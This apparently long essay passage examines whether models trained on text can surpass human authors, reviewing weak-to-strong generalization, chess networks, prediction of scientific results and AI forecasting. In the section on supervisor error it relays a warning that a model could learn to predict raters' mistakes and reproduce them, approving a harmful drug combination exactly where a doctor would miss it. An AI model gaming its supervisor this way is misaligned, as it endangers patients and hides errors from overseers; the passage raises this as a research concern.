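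Part of the explanation is that the student ignores errors that follow no pattern. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which larger networks do this even without any earlier training, because they fit the consistent part of the labels before the scattered mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that the student doesn't need to be larger. In a simple linear model, a student with a limited number of labels cannot reproduce its teacher exactly, and this can be enough to make it better than the teacher. This is a form of averaging, in which the teacher's mistakes cancel out like those of the careless author. The usual limit of averaging also applies. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds, also for linear models, that a student can filter out its teacher's noise, but that anything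 the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits how good the student can get.

The student, GPT-4, had also learned much of what it needed before the teacher labelled anything, from a huge amount of text about ethics, common sense and the other subjects of the tests. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) therefore treats the teacher's labels as a way of drawing out knowledge from pretraining. Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they trained a simple linear classifier to read the correct answers from the network's internal state. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had learned from the weak labels, so the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the network. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%.

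The student also copied some of the teacher's mistakes. It agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, which would be impossible if all the student's answers were correct. Larger students agreed with the teacher less often.

Even recovering the whole gap would not show depth. The ceiling is the larger model's performance after training on correct answers, and on the language tasks people already had most of those answers. GPT-4 did outdo its teacher, but that teacher was far weaker than the people who wrote GPT-4's training text.

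### When the supervisor is wrong

Burns and colleagues hoped that a model's own knowledge could make up for its supervisor's mistakes. Whether this works depends on who besides the supervisor knows the answer.

Suppose the family doctor from the consultation now rates a model's medical advice. If the doctor occasionally approves ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, the mistake is scattered among many correct ratings, so averaging can remove it. If the doctor knows nothing about trastuzumab, the model can use its breadth and draw on what oncologists have written. In both cases people collectively know the answer, and training only has to make the model prefer that answer to the doctor's rating.

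If nobody knows the answer, the training text contains no better opinion for the model to use. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A model trained on their writing would probably have repeated this belief, and doctors rating its answers would have confirmed it. Only depth could have led the model to the bacterium that turned out to cause most ulcers. The extra reward for confidence might even have done harm by reinforcing the common belief against the rare supervisor who doubted it.

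A model that knows the right answer may also fail to give it. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on human ratings might just imitate the raters. In the ibuprofen example, a model that can tell when the doctor will overlook the warfarin can best match the doctor's ratings by approving ibuprofen in exactly those cases. The experiments may understate this danger, because GPT-4's original training had not taught it to predict small models' mistakes.

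Giving the supervisor a better-informed assistant does not fully solve the problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors who had the model apparently did not recognise or trust many of its better answers.

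Labels can record what later happened to patients instead of a supervisor's opinion. *Neurologists-level interpretable CT-based deep neural network for prediction of hemorrhagic transformation* describes a network that predicts from brain scans which stroke patients will bleed into the damaged tissue. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for neurology specialists. The specialists agreed with one another more than with the network, which suggests that they shared some errors that a vote would have preserved. The study did not test the network against a panel of specialists. But a network trained on the specialists' own predictions would have had no way to identify the errors they shared.

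## Chess records and annotated games

Chess records show how good their authors were, which medical records rarely do. Most players have a rating, and chess programs, called engines, can grade every move. Some chess text also comes from engines, which play at a superhuman level. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, puts the year engines definitively surpassed all human players at 2005.

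A player's chess rating rises after a win and falls after a loss. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points, counting a draw as half, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that the average rating on Lichess, a free chess website, was 1525 in 2020, and that 5% of players were below 1000. Ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable.

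Chess text comes in four forms. Suppose White's queen captures a pawn on move 23, and Black can then trap the queen. A bare record shows only "23. Qxb7". A human annotator might add that the capture loses the queen. An engine might add "−4.8", meaning that White is behind by the equivalent of almost five pawns. The fourth form is a record of a game between two engines, which would probably have avoided the trap.

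| Text | What the author had besides the preceding text | How a model could outdo people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare record of a human game | Time to calculate | Averaging, with some breadth |
| Comments by a human annotator | The rest of the game, hours of analysis, often an engine | Mostly breadth |
| Engine evaluations | The engine's search | Depth |
| Game between engines | The engine's search | Depth |

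### Learning from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory of averaging on records of human games. From about a billion Lichess games, they made three training sets, one limited to players rated up to 1000, one to 1300 and one to 1500. They trained a network with 50 million parameters, which they called ChessFormer, on each set to predict the game one character at a time. The training text gave the moves and the result of each game, but not the players' ratings, the board positions or the rules.

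Each network then played 100 games against each of three weakened versions of the engine Stockfish, which had Lichess ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers repeated this at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

The networks limited to 1000 and 1300 exceeded those ratings only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts, and both reached roughly 1500 near a temperature of zero. The network limited to 1500 played at about the level of its training data.

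The first result is a large improvement. If the 2020 figures still held, the weakest training set came from roughly the bottom 5% of Lichess players, and the network played about as well as the average player on the site. A player rated 500 points higher than an opponent should score about 95% against them. But the result is evidence only for averaging, as Zhang and colleagues caution.

They also looked at where the improvement came from. In 100 games played by the network limited to 1000, they compared each move it made near a temperature of zero with 100 moves it might have made at a temperature of 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move. The lower temperature raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8% to just under 40%, and by more than five points in some positions. It also raised how often the network chose the move Stockfish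 rated best, from 23% to 30%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from a few decisive positions. Weak players often play reasonably well until they make a serious mistake, and different players make it in different places. A vote therefore helps most in positions where only some of them would make such a mistake. The figures support this, though the difference between these positions and the rest is one of degree, since the large gains Zhang and colleagues mention start at little more than twice the average.

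### Why the third network failed

The researchers' explanation for the third network is a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. To test this, they measured how much players' choices varied in the same position:

diversity = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂ n

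Here p(y) is the share of players who chose move y, and n is the number of legal moves. The measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players choose every move equally often. On average, it was lower in the training sets with higher rating limits.

This fits the explanation but does not establish it. The measure works only for positions that many players have reached, so it leaves out most of the middlegame. It also can't distinguish players who agree on a good move from players who share an error.

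The network itself may also have been the limit, since all three versions ended up near 1500. But its size alone can't be the reason, because a network of almost the same size played better after learning from other games. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) tested a new chess network against several older ones, including these two, which both read games as strings of characters. Chess-GPT, whose training games had no rating limit, took 28% of the points against the new network, while the ChessFormer limited to 1500 took 11%, which corresponds to a difference of about 200 rating points.

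### Maia and predictable mistakes

The idea for the ChessFormer study came from Maia, a group of networks that predict human moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe nine of them, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one narrow range of ratings, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Unlike ChessFormer, Maia takes the board position as input. It plays the move it predicts a human would be most likely to make, without looking ahead.

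Zhang and colleagues report that the version of Maia for the lowest rating range plays at about 1500, and *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives its Lichess rating for fast games as 1487. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compare playing against this version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

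They also report that every Maia model plays above the rating range it learned from. If so, players rated above 1500 still make mistakes that averaging can remove, and ChessFormer's failure at that level may have had more to do with playing without a board. The evidence is inconclusive because Maia's ratings come from Lichess games against people, and most people there rarely play programs.

Averaging did not remove all of Maia's mistakes. Even when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so many players must be making the same mistake. In one example from Anderson and colleagues, the networks predict that players rated below about 1500 will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move.

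Each Maia is best at predicting players near its own level, so players at a given level must share some mistakes. CSSLab had thought weak players might instead play good moves mixed with random blunders. The shared mistakes help explain why averaging turns 1100-rated play into 1500-rated play rather than perfect play.

A network can predict such a mistake even if it has the information needed to avoid it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that takes the players' ratings as input. They collected more than a million positions in which it blundered when given low ratings but found the best move when given high ones. Simple classifiers applied to the network's internal state could identify 172 features of a position, such as threats to particular pieces, with about 96% accuracy at every rating.

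The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer to choose the best move. In the lowest range of ratings, its accuracy on new positions rose from 14% to 83%. The rest of the network had evidently kept much of the knowledge needed to play well, even when it was predicting weak play. However, Maia-2 had also learned from stronger players, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can gain this knowledge from weak players' games alone.

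### Learning from grandmasters

Networks that learn from the world's best chess players have so far played much worse than the people they copy, even though averaging can add 400 points when a network learns from weak players.

Badanin's network has 210 million parameters and learned from 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. It took 28% of the points against a version of Stockfish limited to a nominal rating of 2000. After further training on games with at least one player rated 2200 or above, it took about 35%. Badanin then made 14 versions that imitated individual top players, past and present, and all of them stayed within 40 rating points of the network they started from. A world-class grandmaster would beat that version of Stockfish in nearly every game.

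Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with smaller networks in *Mixture of Masters*. They trained ten networks, each on the games of a different grandmaster. The games had an average rating of 2817. Even with the best starting point, these networks took only about 60% of the points against Stockfish's weakest setting, partly because a single illegal move lost the game.

One likely cause is that the record contains a grandmaster's moves but not the calculation behind them. Averaging doesn't replace the missing calculation, and it can make the predictor's moves worse when only a few strong players find the best one. Frisoni and colleagues argue that networks trained on many players' games suppress rare but effective choices for this reason.

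Breadth can also help a predictor trained on bare records of human games, because players know different openings and the first few moves indicate who is likely to be playing. But a panel of strong players could have found every move these experiments produced.

### Comments written after the game

A human annotator usually knows how the game ended. Suppose an annotator who has seen White resign on move 31 comments on move 23 that White never recovered from it. A text predictor that has read only the first 23 moves has to judge the position instead. If White loses 70% of such games and wins the rest, even a perfect judge has an average log loss of 0.88 bits on the result, because the result depends on mistakes the players have yet to make.

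Many records give the result in a heading above the moves. The model can then use the result, as the annotator could, to label a move decisive without working out whether it was.

When the result isn't given, predicting a comment that White is losing well takes better judgement than the annotator needed. It seldom takes better judgement than people have, because a panel of grandmasters with a day to study the position could usually tell whether White was losing. Most other comments explain openings, plans or the players' earlier games, so predicting them takes breadth. Predicting a comment might take depth only if the panel could not have reached the same judgement without seeing the rest of the game.

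Annotators can also check their comments with an engine, so when a person writes "a decisive mistake", the assessment may come from Stockfish. Predicting that comment can require the same ability as predicting an engine's evaluation.

There is little evidence about how much chess a model learns from comments. ChessGPT-base, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, learned from games, books and forum posts. It played 200 games against Badanin's much smaller network, which had learned only from moves, and won 10, drew 32 and lost 158. But the two models had also learned from different games, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the comments.

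### Learning from an engine

Engine evaluations are common in chess records. Any Lichess player can ask the site for an analysis, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found evaluations in about 10% of its games. The best-known test of what a network can learn from such evaluations is in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), originally titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*.

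The researchers took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This gave 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They converted each evaluation into a chance of winning with the formula

chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)),

where c is the engine's score in hundredths of a pawn. A score of −4.8 pawns, for example, gives a chance of about 15%.

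The researchers divided the chance of winning, from 0% to 100%, into 128 equal intervals and trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict the interval for a given position and move, both written as text. This is close to predicting the number after a move in an annotated game, though it covers every legal move instead of only the one played. To choose a move, the program predicts the interval for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning, without looking further ahead.

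The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

This success also depended on the form of the data. A network of 9 million parameters solved 83% of puzzles when trained on evaluations of every legal move, but 66% when trained on only Stockfish's preferred move. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the much larger number of evaluations. The record of a game between engines contains only the moves they chose, so a network probably learns less per position from it than from a fully annotated game.

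Partial progress also helps in predicting chess evaluations, unlike in reversing a hash. A network that can only count pieces predicts many evaluations better than chance, and learning to detect threats improves its predictions further. In a tournament between programs, ratings rose with network size, from 2025 at 9 million parameters to 2259 at 136 million and 2299 at 270 million.

It is uncertain whether this is grandmaster strength. On Lichess, the largest network was rated 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people often resign positions the network might have failed to win, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" because nobody has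 tested networks of this kind in slow games, where people have more time to think.

The strongest people are rated about 3000, according to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), so this network was better than almost everyone but not clearly better than the best. *Chessformer*, which is unrelated to the similarly named ChessFormer, describes a more recent network that may be clearly better than the best people. Monroe and colleagues trained this network, which has 191 million parameters, on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. It learned to predict who won and what share of Leela's search went to each possible move.

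In a tournament that fixed the rating of Ruoss's largest network at 2299, the new network was rated 2374 when it chose a move in a single pass and 2466 when it evaluated every legal move. The single-pass version used less than 2% as much computation as Ruoss's network. These ratings come from games between programs, so they don't show how the new network would do against the best human players.

A model of ordinary text needs a clue that it should predict an engine's moves rather than a person's. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests starting the text with a statement that two Stockfish engines are playing, then using the moves the model predicts. Without such a clue, the best predictor of a human game would output human moves, even if it could compute better ones. The clue doesn't guarantee strong play, because the model must also have learned how the engine plays.

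### Beating people and beating the source

One objection is that the engine example is trivial, because Stockfish was already superhuman and a network that learns from its evaluations has only copied what a program could already do.

This objection is right that the ability came from another program, but it doesn't show that human skill limits what the model can learn. If the training text includes Stockfish's evaluations, a model that judges positions as well as Stockfish has a lower loss than one that judges them only as well as a grandmaster.

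Copying an engine also takes more than memorising its answers, because almost every game soon reaches positions that have never occurred before. Stockfish evaluates these positions by searching through possible continuations, while the network has to estimate the result without searching. Ruoss and colleagues regard their network as evidence that a network can be trained to approximate a complicated search algorithm in a single pass.

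A network that played better than a panel of grandmasters working without computers would therefore have depth relative to people. But the engine also counts as an author because it produced some of the training data, and a panel that included the engine could use its evaluations too. Beating the human panel would not show that the network could go beyond every author.

Ruoss's network was much weaker than Stockfish, the program that produced its training data. Against other programs on Lichess, the network was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2713 using the same 50 milliseconds per move as it had for the training data. With that gap, the network should take only about 8% of the points against Stockfish.

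The ChessFormer network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played better than those players, but no better than an average Lichess player. Ruoss's network played better than almost all humans, but not better than the program it learned from.

In principle, a model could surpass even a superhuman source by averaging. Stockfish makes more mistakes when limited to 50 milliseconds, and some of them may be unrelated from one position to the next. A network that learned a general rule from billions of evaluations might average out some of these mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues think their method is unlikely to do significantly better than its source, and so far it has not come close.

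A model that beats another engine has not necessarily gone beyond its own source. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a position in which a network trained for Leela correctly rated a draw the most likely result and gave the only saving move a probability of 93%. Stockfish evaluated the position as clearly lost, even after examining 11 billion positions. The network's judgement was impressive, but it had learned from Leela's games, not from Stockfish's evaluations.

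Leela itself improves by combining a network with search. The engine uses its network to choose which continuations to examine, plays games against itself, and trains the network to predict the moves the search favours. The improved network makes the next search stronger. This process requires neither human authors nor an existing superhuman engine, but the progress comes from search and game results as well as from prediction.

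Rewarding a network directly for winning can also take it somewhat beyond imitation. Miłosz and colleagues started with a network that had learned from Leela's search and trained it further by having it play against itself without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. In 71% of the puzzles it had originally failed, the network had ranked the correct move second. The extra training raised some of these moves to first place, but it solved none of the failed puzzles where the original network had given the correct move a probability below about 5%.

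## Results sections of scientific papers

A chess engine's evaluation follows from the position on the board, so a model that has read the moves has all the information it needs, but a scientific result comes from outside the text. A paper's introduction and methods describe what the researchers wanted to know and what they did, and its results describe what they then observed, which is hidden from the model. Predicting those results seems to be the clearest case in ordinary writing where a model needs depth. If people could predict the result, the experiment would often be unnecessary, so a model that could predict it from the methods would be doing what the researchers and their whole field could not do before the experiment.

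The argument applies to only some results. Scientists often run experiments whose outcome they expect, to measure the size of an effect or convince doubters. A paper's title and abstract also usually state the main finding, and the authors finish the introduction after they know it, so they can pick the background that turned out to matter. A model that reads a paper from the top therefore has to predict an unknown finding mainly in the title and abstract. By the results section, it often has only the details left to predict.

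### What a result consists of

Suppose 80 students learn lists of words, half of them in a room that smells of rosemary. The paper might report four things.

| What the paper reports | What it takes to predict it | Route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both groups remember the first and last words on a list best | Knowing the literature on memory | Breadth |
| The rosemary group remembers slightly more words | Pooling many small studies that disagree | Averaging, with some breadth |
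| The benefit appears only in the afternoon, for a reason nobody has thought of | A new theory | Depth |
| The groups remember 11.3 and 10.8 words on average | Knowing which students will turn up and how they will feel | None, because it is chance |

Pooling earlier studies can give a predictor a large advantage without any new idea. Suppose rosemary raises recall by a fifth of the standard deviation between students. A study with 40 students in each group will still find the opposite about 19% of the time by chance. A psychologist who remembers one earlier study of this size and predicts the same direction will be right about 70% of the time. Someone who averages twenty such studies will almost certainly know the true direction and will be right 81% of the time. Even someone with a perfect theory of rosemary could not do better, because the remaining 19% depends on which students take part.

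Scientists already pool studies this way in meta-analyses, so a panel with enough time could match a model that did the same. Pooling preserves any flaw that the studies share. If the students in every study guessed its purpose and tried harder when they smelled rosemary, the average would overstate rosemary's effect. It would still predict the next paper's results well, because that study would probably have the same flaw.

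The afternoon effect is harder to classify. Until somebody has a theory that explains it, a real pattern looks just like a fluke. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, illustrate the difference between ignorance and chance with a table tennis match. A fan can learn more about the players but can't foresee the breeze that moves the ball. In a new field of research, nobody knows in advance how much of the uncertainty is due to chance.

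### Picking the real abstract

Luo and colleagues built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The test-taker had to pick the real version, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

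The 171 neuroscientists who took the test had ten years' experience on average and judged nine cases each, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. They were right 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% when the researchers counted only the 20% of answers for which people rated their own expertise highest. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, and all of them beat the human average.

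The researchers calculated each model's perplexity on both versions and took the less surprising version as its choice, rather than asking it to answer in words. BrainBench therefore tests text prediction directly. Base models did better than the same models after further training for conversation. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

Memorisation probably does not explain the result. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have appeared online in draft. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that did not include the test abstracts, and it too beat the human average. The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, without the background and methods, so they were not simply picking out sentences that read oddly.

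The comparison uses the average accuracy of neuroscientists working alone, which is an easier standard than any of the three baselines. If their mistakes were independent and all the cases equally hard, a majority vote of eleven neuroscientists, each right 63.4% of the time, would be right 82% of the time, slightly more often than the models. Real neuroscientists share some mistakes, so a vote would gain less, but averaging could still account for much of the models' lead. Breadth across subfields seems to matter less, since people who considered themselves experts on a case were only about three percentage points more accurate than the rest. However, self-ratings are a rough guide to what someone knows.

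The models did more than reproduce the neuroscientists' judgement with less noise, because they tended to find different cases hard. The difficulty of a case for people had a correlation of only 0.15 with its difficulty for a model, while the correlation between two models averaged 0.75. Luo and colleagues suspect that results in neuroscience depend on many noisy, intertwined signals from across its subfields, and that step-by-step reasoning would therefore not help. If so, the models worked somewhat like the psychologist who pools twenty studies, but with thousands of papers and without working out which ones were relevant.

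A follow-up experiment makes it harder to argue that the models have a theory of the brain. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small networks from scratch on 20 years of neuroscience papers, using GPT-2's architecture in three sizes from 124 million to 774 million parameters. They trained some networks on the normal text and others on the text with every character in reverse order. In both groups, the smallest networks matched the neuroscientists on BrainBench and the largest beat them. The reversed networks scored slightly higher, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

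A network that reads backwards sees the conclusion before the methods, so it can't be predicting the result from the experiment. But BrainBench scores the probability of the whole abstract, which one can calculate in either order:

P(methods) × P(result | methods) = P(result) × P(methods | result).

A network can therefore do well by learning which results tend to go with which methods, whichever comes first. Recognising which of two results fits a study is easier than producing the result, because someone has already ruled out the other possibilities.

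These networks were trained only to predict text and had no chance to reason in writing. Their success is good evidence that text prediction alone can beat individual experts at this task, but weak evidence for depth, because nobody has given a panel of neuroscientists a month with the literature and the same 200 cases.

### Experiments on people

Social scientists have run a fairer comparison, in which people's forecasts are pooled before being compared with the model's. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants across the United States. In a typical experiment, some people read one message, others read another, and both groups answer the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 profiles of imaginary Americans and asked how each would respond. They estimated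 each effect from the difference between the simulated groups.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues put the correlation at 0.85. It remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. But people's pooled forecasts were about as accurate. In a second set of 15 very large studies, both GPT-4 and the pooled forecasts of experts were less accurate. Pooling people's forecasts therefore removes GPT-4's lead in both sets.

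Predicted effects can correlate perfectly with the real ones and still be the wrong size, as when three effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. GPT-4 overestimated effects about twofold, and taz's *Der berechenbare Mensch* notes that human forecasters overestimated them too. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that combining the model's predictions with people's gave better results than either alone. One would expect this if their errors were partly independent.

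Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, also found a near tie between GPT-4 and human experts. They compared forecasts from models and 119 experts for one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's.

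Survey experiments are also unusual in science because they measure how ordinary people respond to words. A model that simulates the writers of the internet can already roughly imitate the participants. If it simulates many people and averages their answers, it can predict the participants' average answer without a theory of persuasion and without being cleverer than any of them. This takes only the human abilities that the ceiling argument allows. Simulating people would help much less with predicting how a protein behaves.

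### Physics, chemistry and biology

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict experimental results in the natural sciences. Its 405 questions were based on experiments published after March 2025, across 33 subfields. Each question described the set-up and the measurements and asked for the outcome. About 40% were multiple choice, 32% required an answer in words, and 28% required a number within a range that experts considered acceptable. The models could not search the web.

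Fifteen models were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions, which had three or four options each, and got everything else wrong would score between 10% and 13%.

The researchers gave each question to a person who worked in its subfield, so the models had little to gain from breadth. Each expert worked alone, so the models may still have had an advantage from averaging, but only some models scored higher than the experts, by at most about six points. A vote among several specialists might have eliminated that lead.

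The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Before seeing the answer, each expert rated how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible and about 80% of the time on those they rated very feasible. If every question had been at one of these two extremes, an overall score of 20% would mean that about a fifth of the results followed from what the experts knew. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how feasible they rated a question.

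The models were also more accurate on questions that the experts had rated as feasible. The opposite pattern would have been a sign of depth, because the models would have succeeded where the experts saw no way to predict the result.

When experts added relevant facts from earlier papers, the models' accuracy rose by only about three points on average. Most models did better when the list included facts they could already recall, which resembles the failures to combine invented facts silently. Asking the models to write their own background usually made their predictions worse, so part of the difficulty was knowing which facts mattered.

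*SciPredict* reports much less favorable results for models than BrainBench does. One likely reason is that producing a number is harder than choosing between two abstracts. The models also differed. The *SciPredict* models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all had training beyond text prediction and had to state their answers in words, while BrainBench took its answers from the models' probabilities. Newer models have since replaced the strongest of the fifteen.

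### Machine-learning experiments

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in October 2026. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs entered in past machine-learning competitions, made them, and measured the new scores. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 added a second predictor to a program that identified who wrote a text and averaged the two predictors, which lowered the program's loss from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models then read each proposal and the altered code, and predicted the score. The analysis covers 269 of the proposals.

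The researchers measured success by R², the share of variance that the predictions and outcomes have in common. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.49, Fable 5.1 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra 0.38. Two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, reached only 0.18 and 0.13. In 82% of cases, Opus correctly predicted whether a change would help or harm. Some of its errors were probably due to chance, because many changes had such small effects that their direction may have depended on how the data happened to be split.

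Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the score moved by two standard deviations, for example, Opus predicted about 1.2. But even the best predictions vary less than the outcomes if the available information explains only half the variance. Dividing Opus's R² by the slope of its predictions (0.61) shows that each extra point of predicted change went with only about 0.8 points of actual change. By this measure, the models slightly exaggerated the changes, as GPT-4 did in the social science experiments.

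The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether the models beat machine-learning engineers, or how. It does show that the ability came only partly from text prediction. Having Opus reason more before answering raised its R² from 0.35 to 0.49, and developers train models to reason with methods that go beyond predicting text.

| Study | Human opponent | Result | Training beyond text prediction |
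| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues | Neuroscientists working alone | Models 81%, people 63% | Only some models, which did worse |
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | Pooled forecasts | About equal | Yes |
| Lippert and colleagues | Pooled forecasts of 119 experts | Correlations of 0.89 and 0.87 | Yes |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Specialists working alone | Models 14–26%, people about 20% | Yes |
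| Bansal and colleagues | None | R² from 0.13 to 0.49 | Yes |

In the five studies, text predictors had a large lead only over people who worked alone and often outside their speciality. None of the studies tested a panel of specialists who could discuss the questions.

### News reports and forecasts

Journalists also write after the event, and news has the same parts as a scientific result. Some of it can be predicted from a published timetable, and some from how often similar things have happened. The rest depends on causes nobody yet understands or on chance.

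Researchers can test how well a model predicts the news by asking about events that have not happened yet. Questions about past events are less reliable because the model may have been exposed to the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, gives this reason for distrusting several papers that claimed models had matched the best human forecasters, though it accepts that tests on past events have other uses.

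The strongest forecasting systems do much more than predict text. They search for news, break a question into smaller ones and combine several models, and some use models trained for forecasting. Their results show what programs built on text predictors can do, but are at most indirect evidence about text prediction itself.

These systems now beat individual human forecasters. On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck plays a large part in a single contest. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies compares such results to exhibition matches.

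A crowd is harder to beat, because averaging helps it too. The main test against a crowd is ForecastBench, which asks for probabilities on questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and on questions that a program generates from data such as share prices. The human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from this median. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

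Averaging alone therefore can't explain the systems' performance, unless they average better than 39 of the best forecasters do. But people may have done some of the averaging for them. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the deadline, and that price already combines the judgements of many traders. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by simply repeating it.

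On ForecastBench's scale, answering 50% to every question scores 50, and repeating the market price scores about 71. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both lower than if they had copied it. Of 527 entries, including those from outside companies, 442 scored significantly below the price. After a correction for the number of entries, none scored significantly above it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, at about 77 and 76. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, because the companies don't publish what their systems read.

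The human side of the comparison has weaknesses too. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them to newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they also worked largely alone, although trials have found that teams who discuss their forecasts do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is right about teams. ForecastBench takes a vote of experts rather than convening a panel to discuss the questions.

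Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on decisions by the US central bank. An AI system did as well as the market, and its written explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters had beaten the market on the same kind of question. To beat a market, a forecaster has to see something the average trader has missed, and can't do that by copying the price or averaging it with similar opinions.

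Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, so averaging helps both sides. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team was 20 points behind per question on a scale where zero is a tie. By spring 2026 it was 1.25 points behind, a difference that could easily be chance. Metaculus chose the AI team from 173 entrants in that season's tournament.

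The most likely explanation for this progress is how much the systems can read. Telling the Future estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take the author a week. For one question, a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for hints about the Pope's travel. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas at almost every step a model can look up how often similar events have happened. The advantage comes from speed as well as breadth, because a large enough panel with translators could do the same reading in several months, but the event would usually be over by then.

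Conditional questions, which ask how one event would affect another, leave forecasters with less to look up. It is easy to find how often governments lose elections, but much harder to find out whether a particular government's defeat would make a stock market crash more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) says that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. A test about a year earlier found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts whom the blog's author consulted thought they were still behind the best superforecasters on these.

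## Whether training on text produces the depth it rewards

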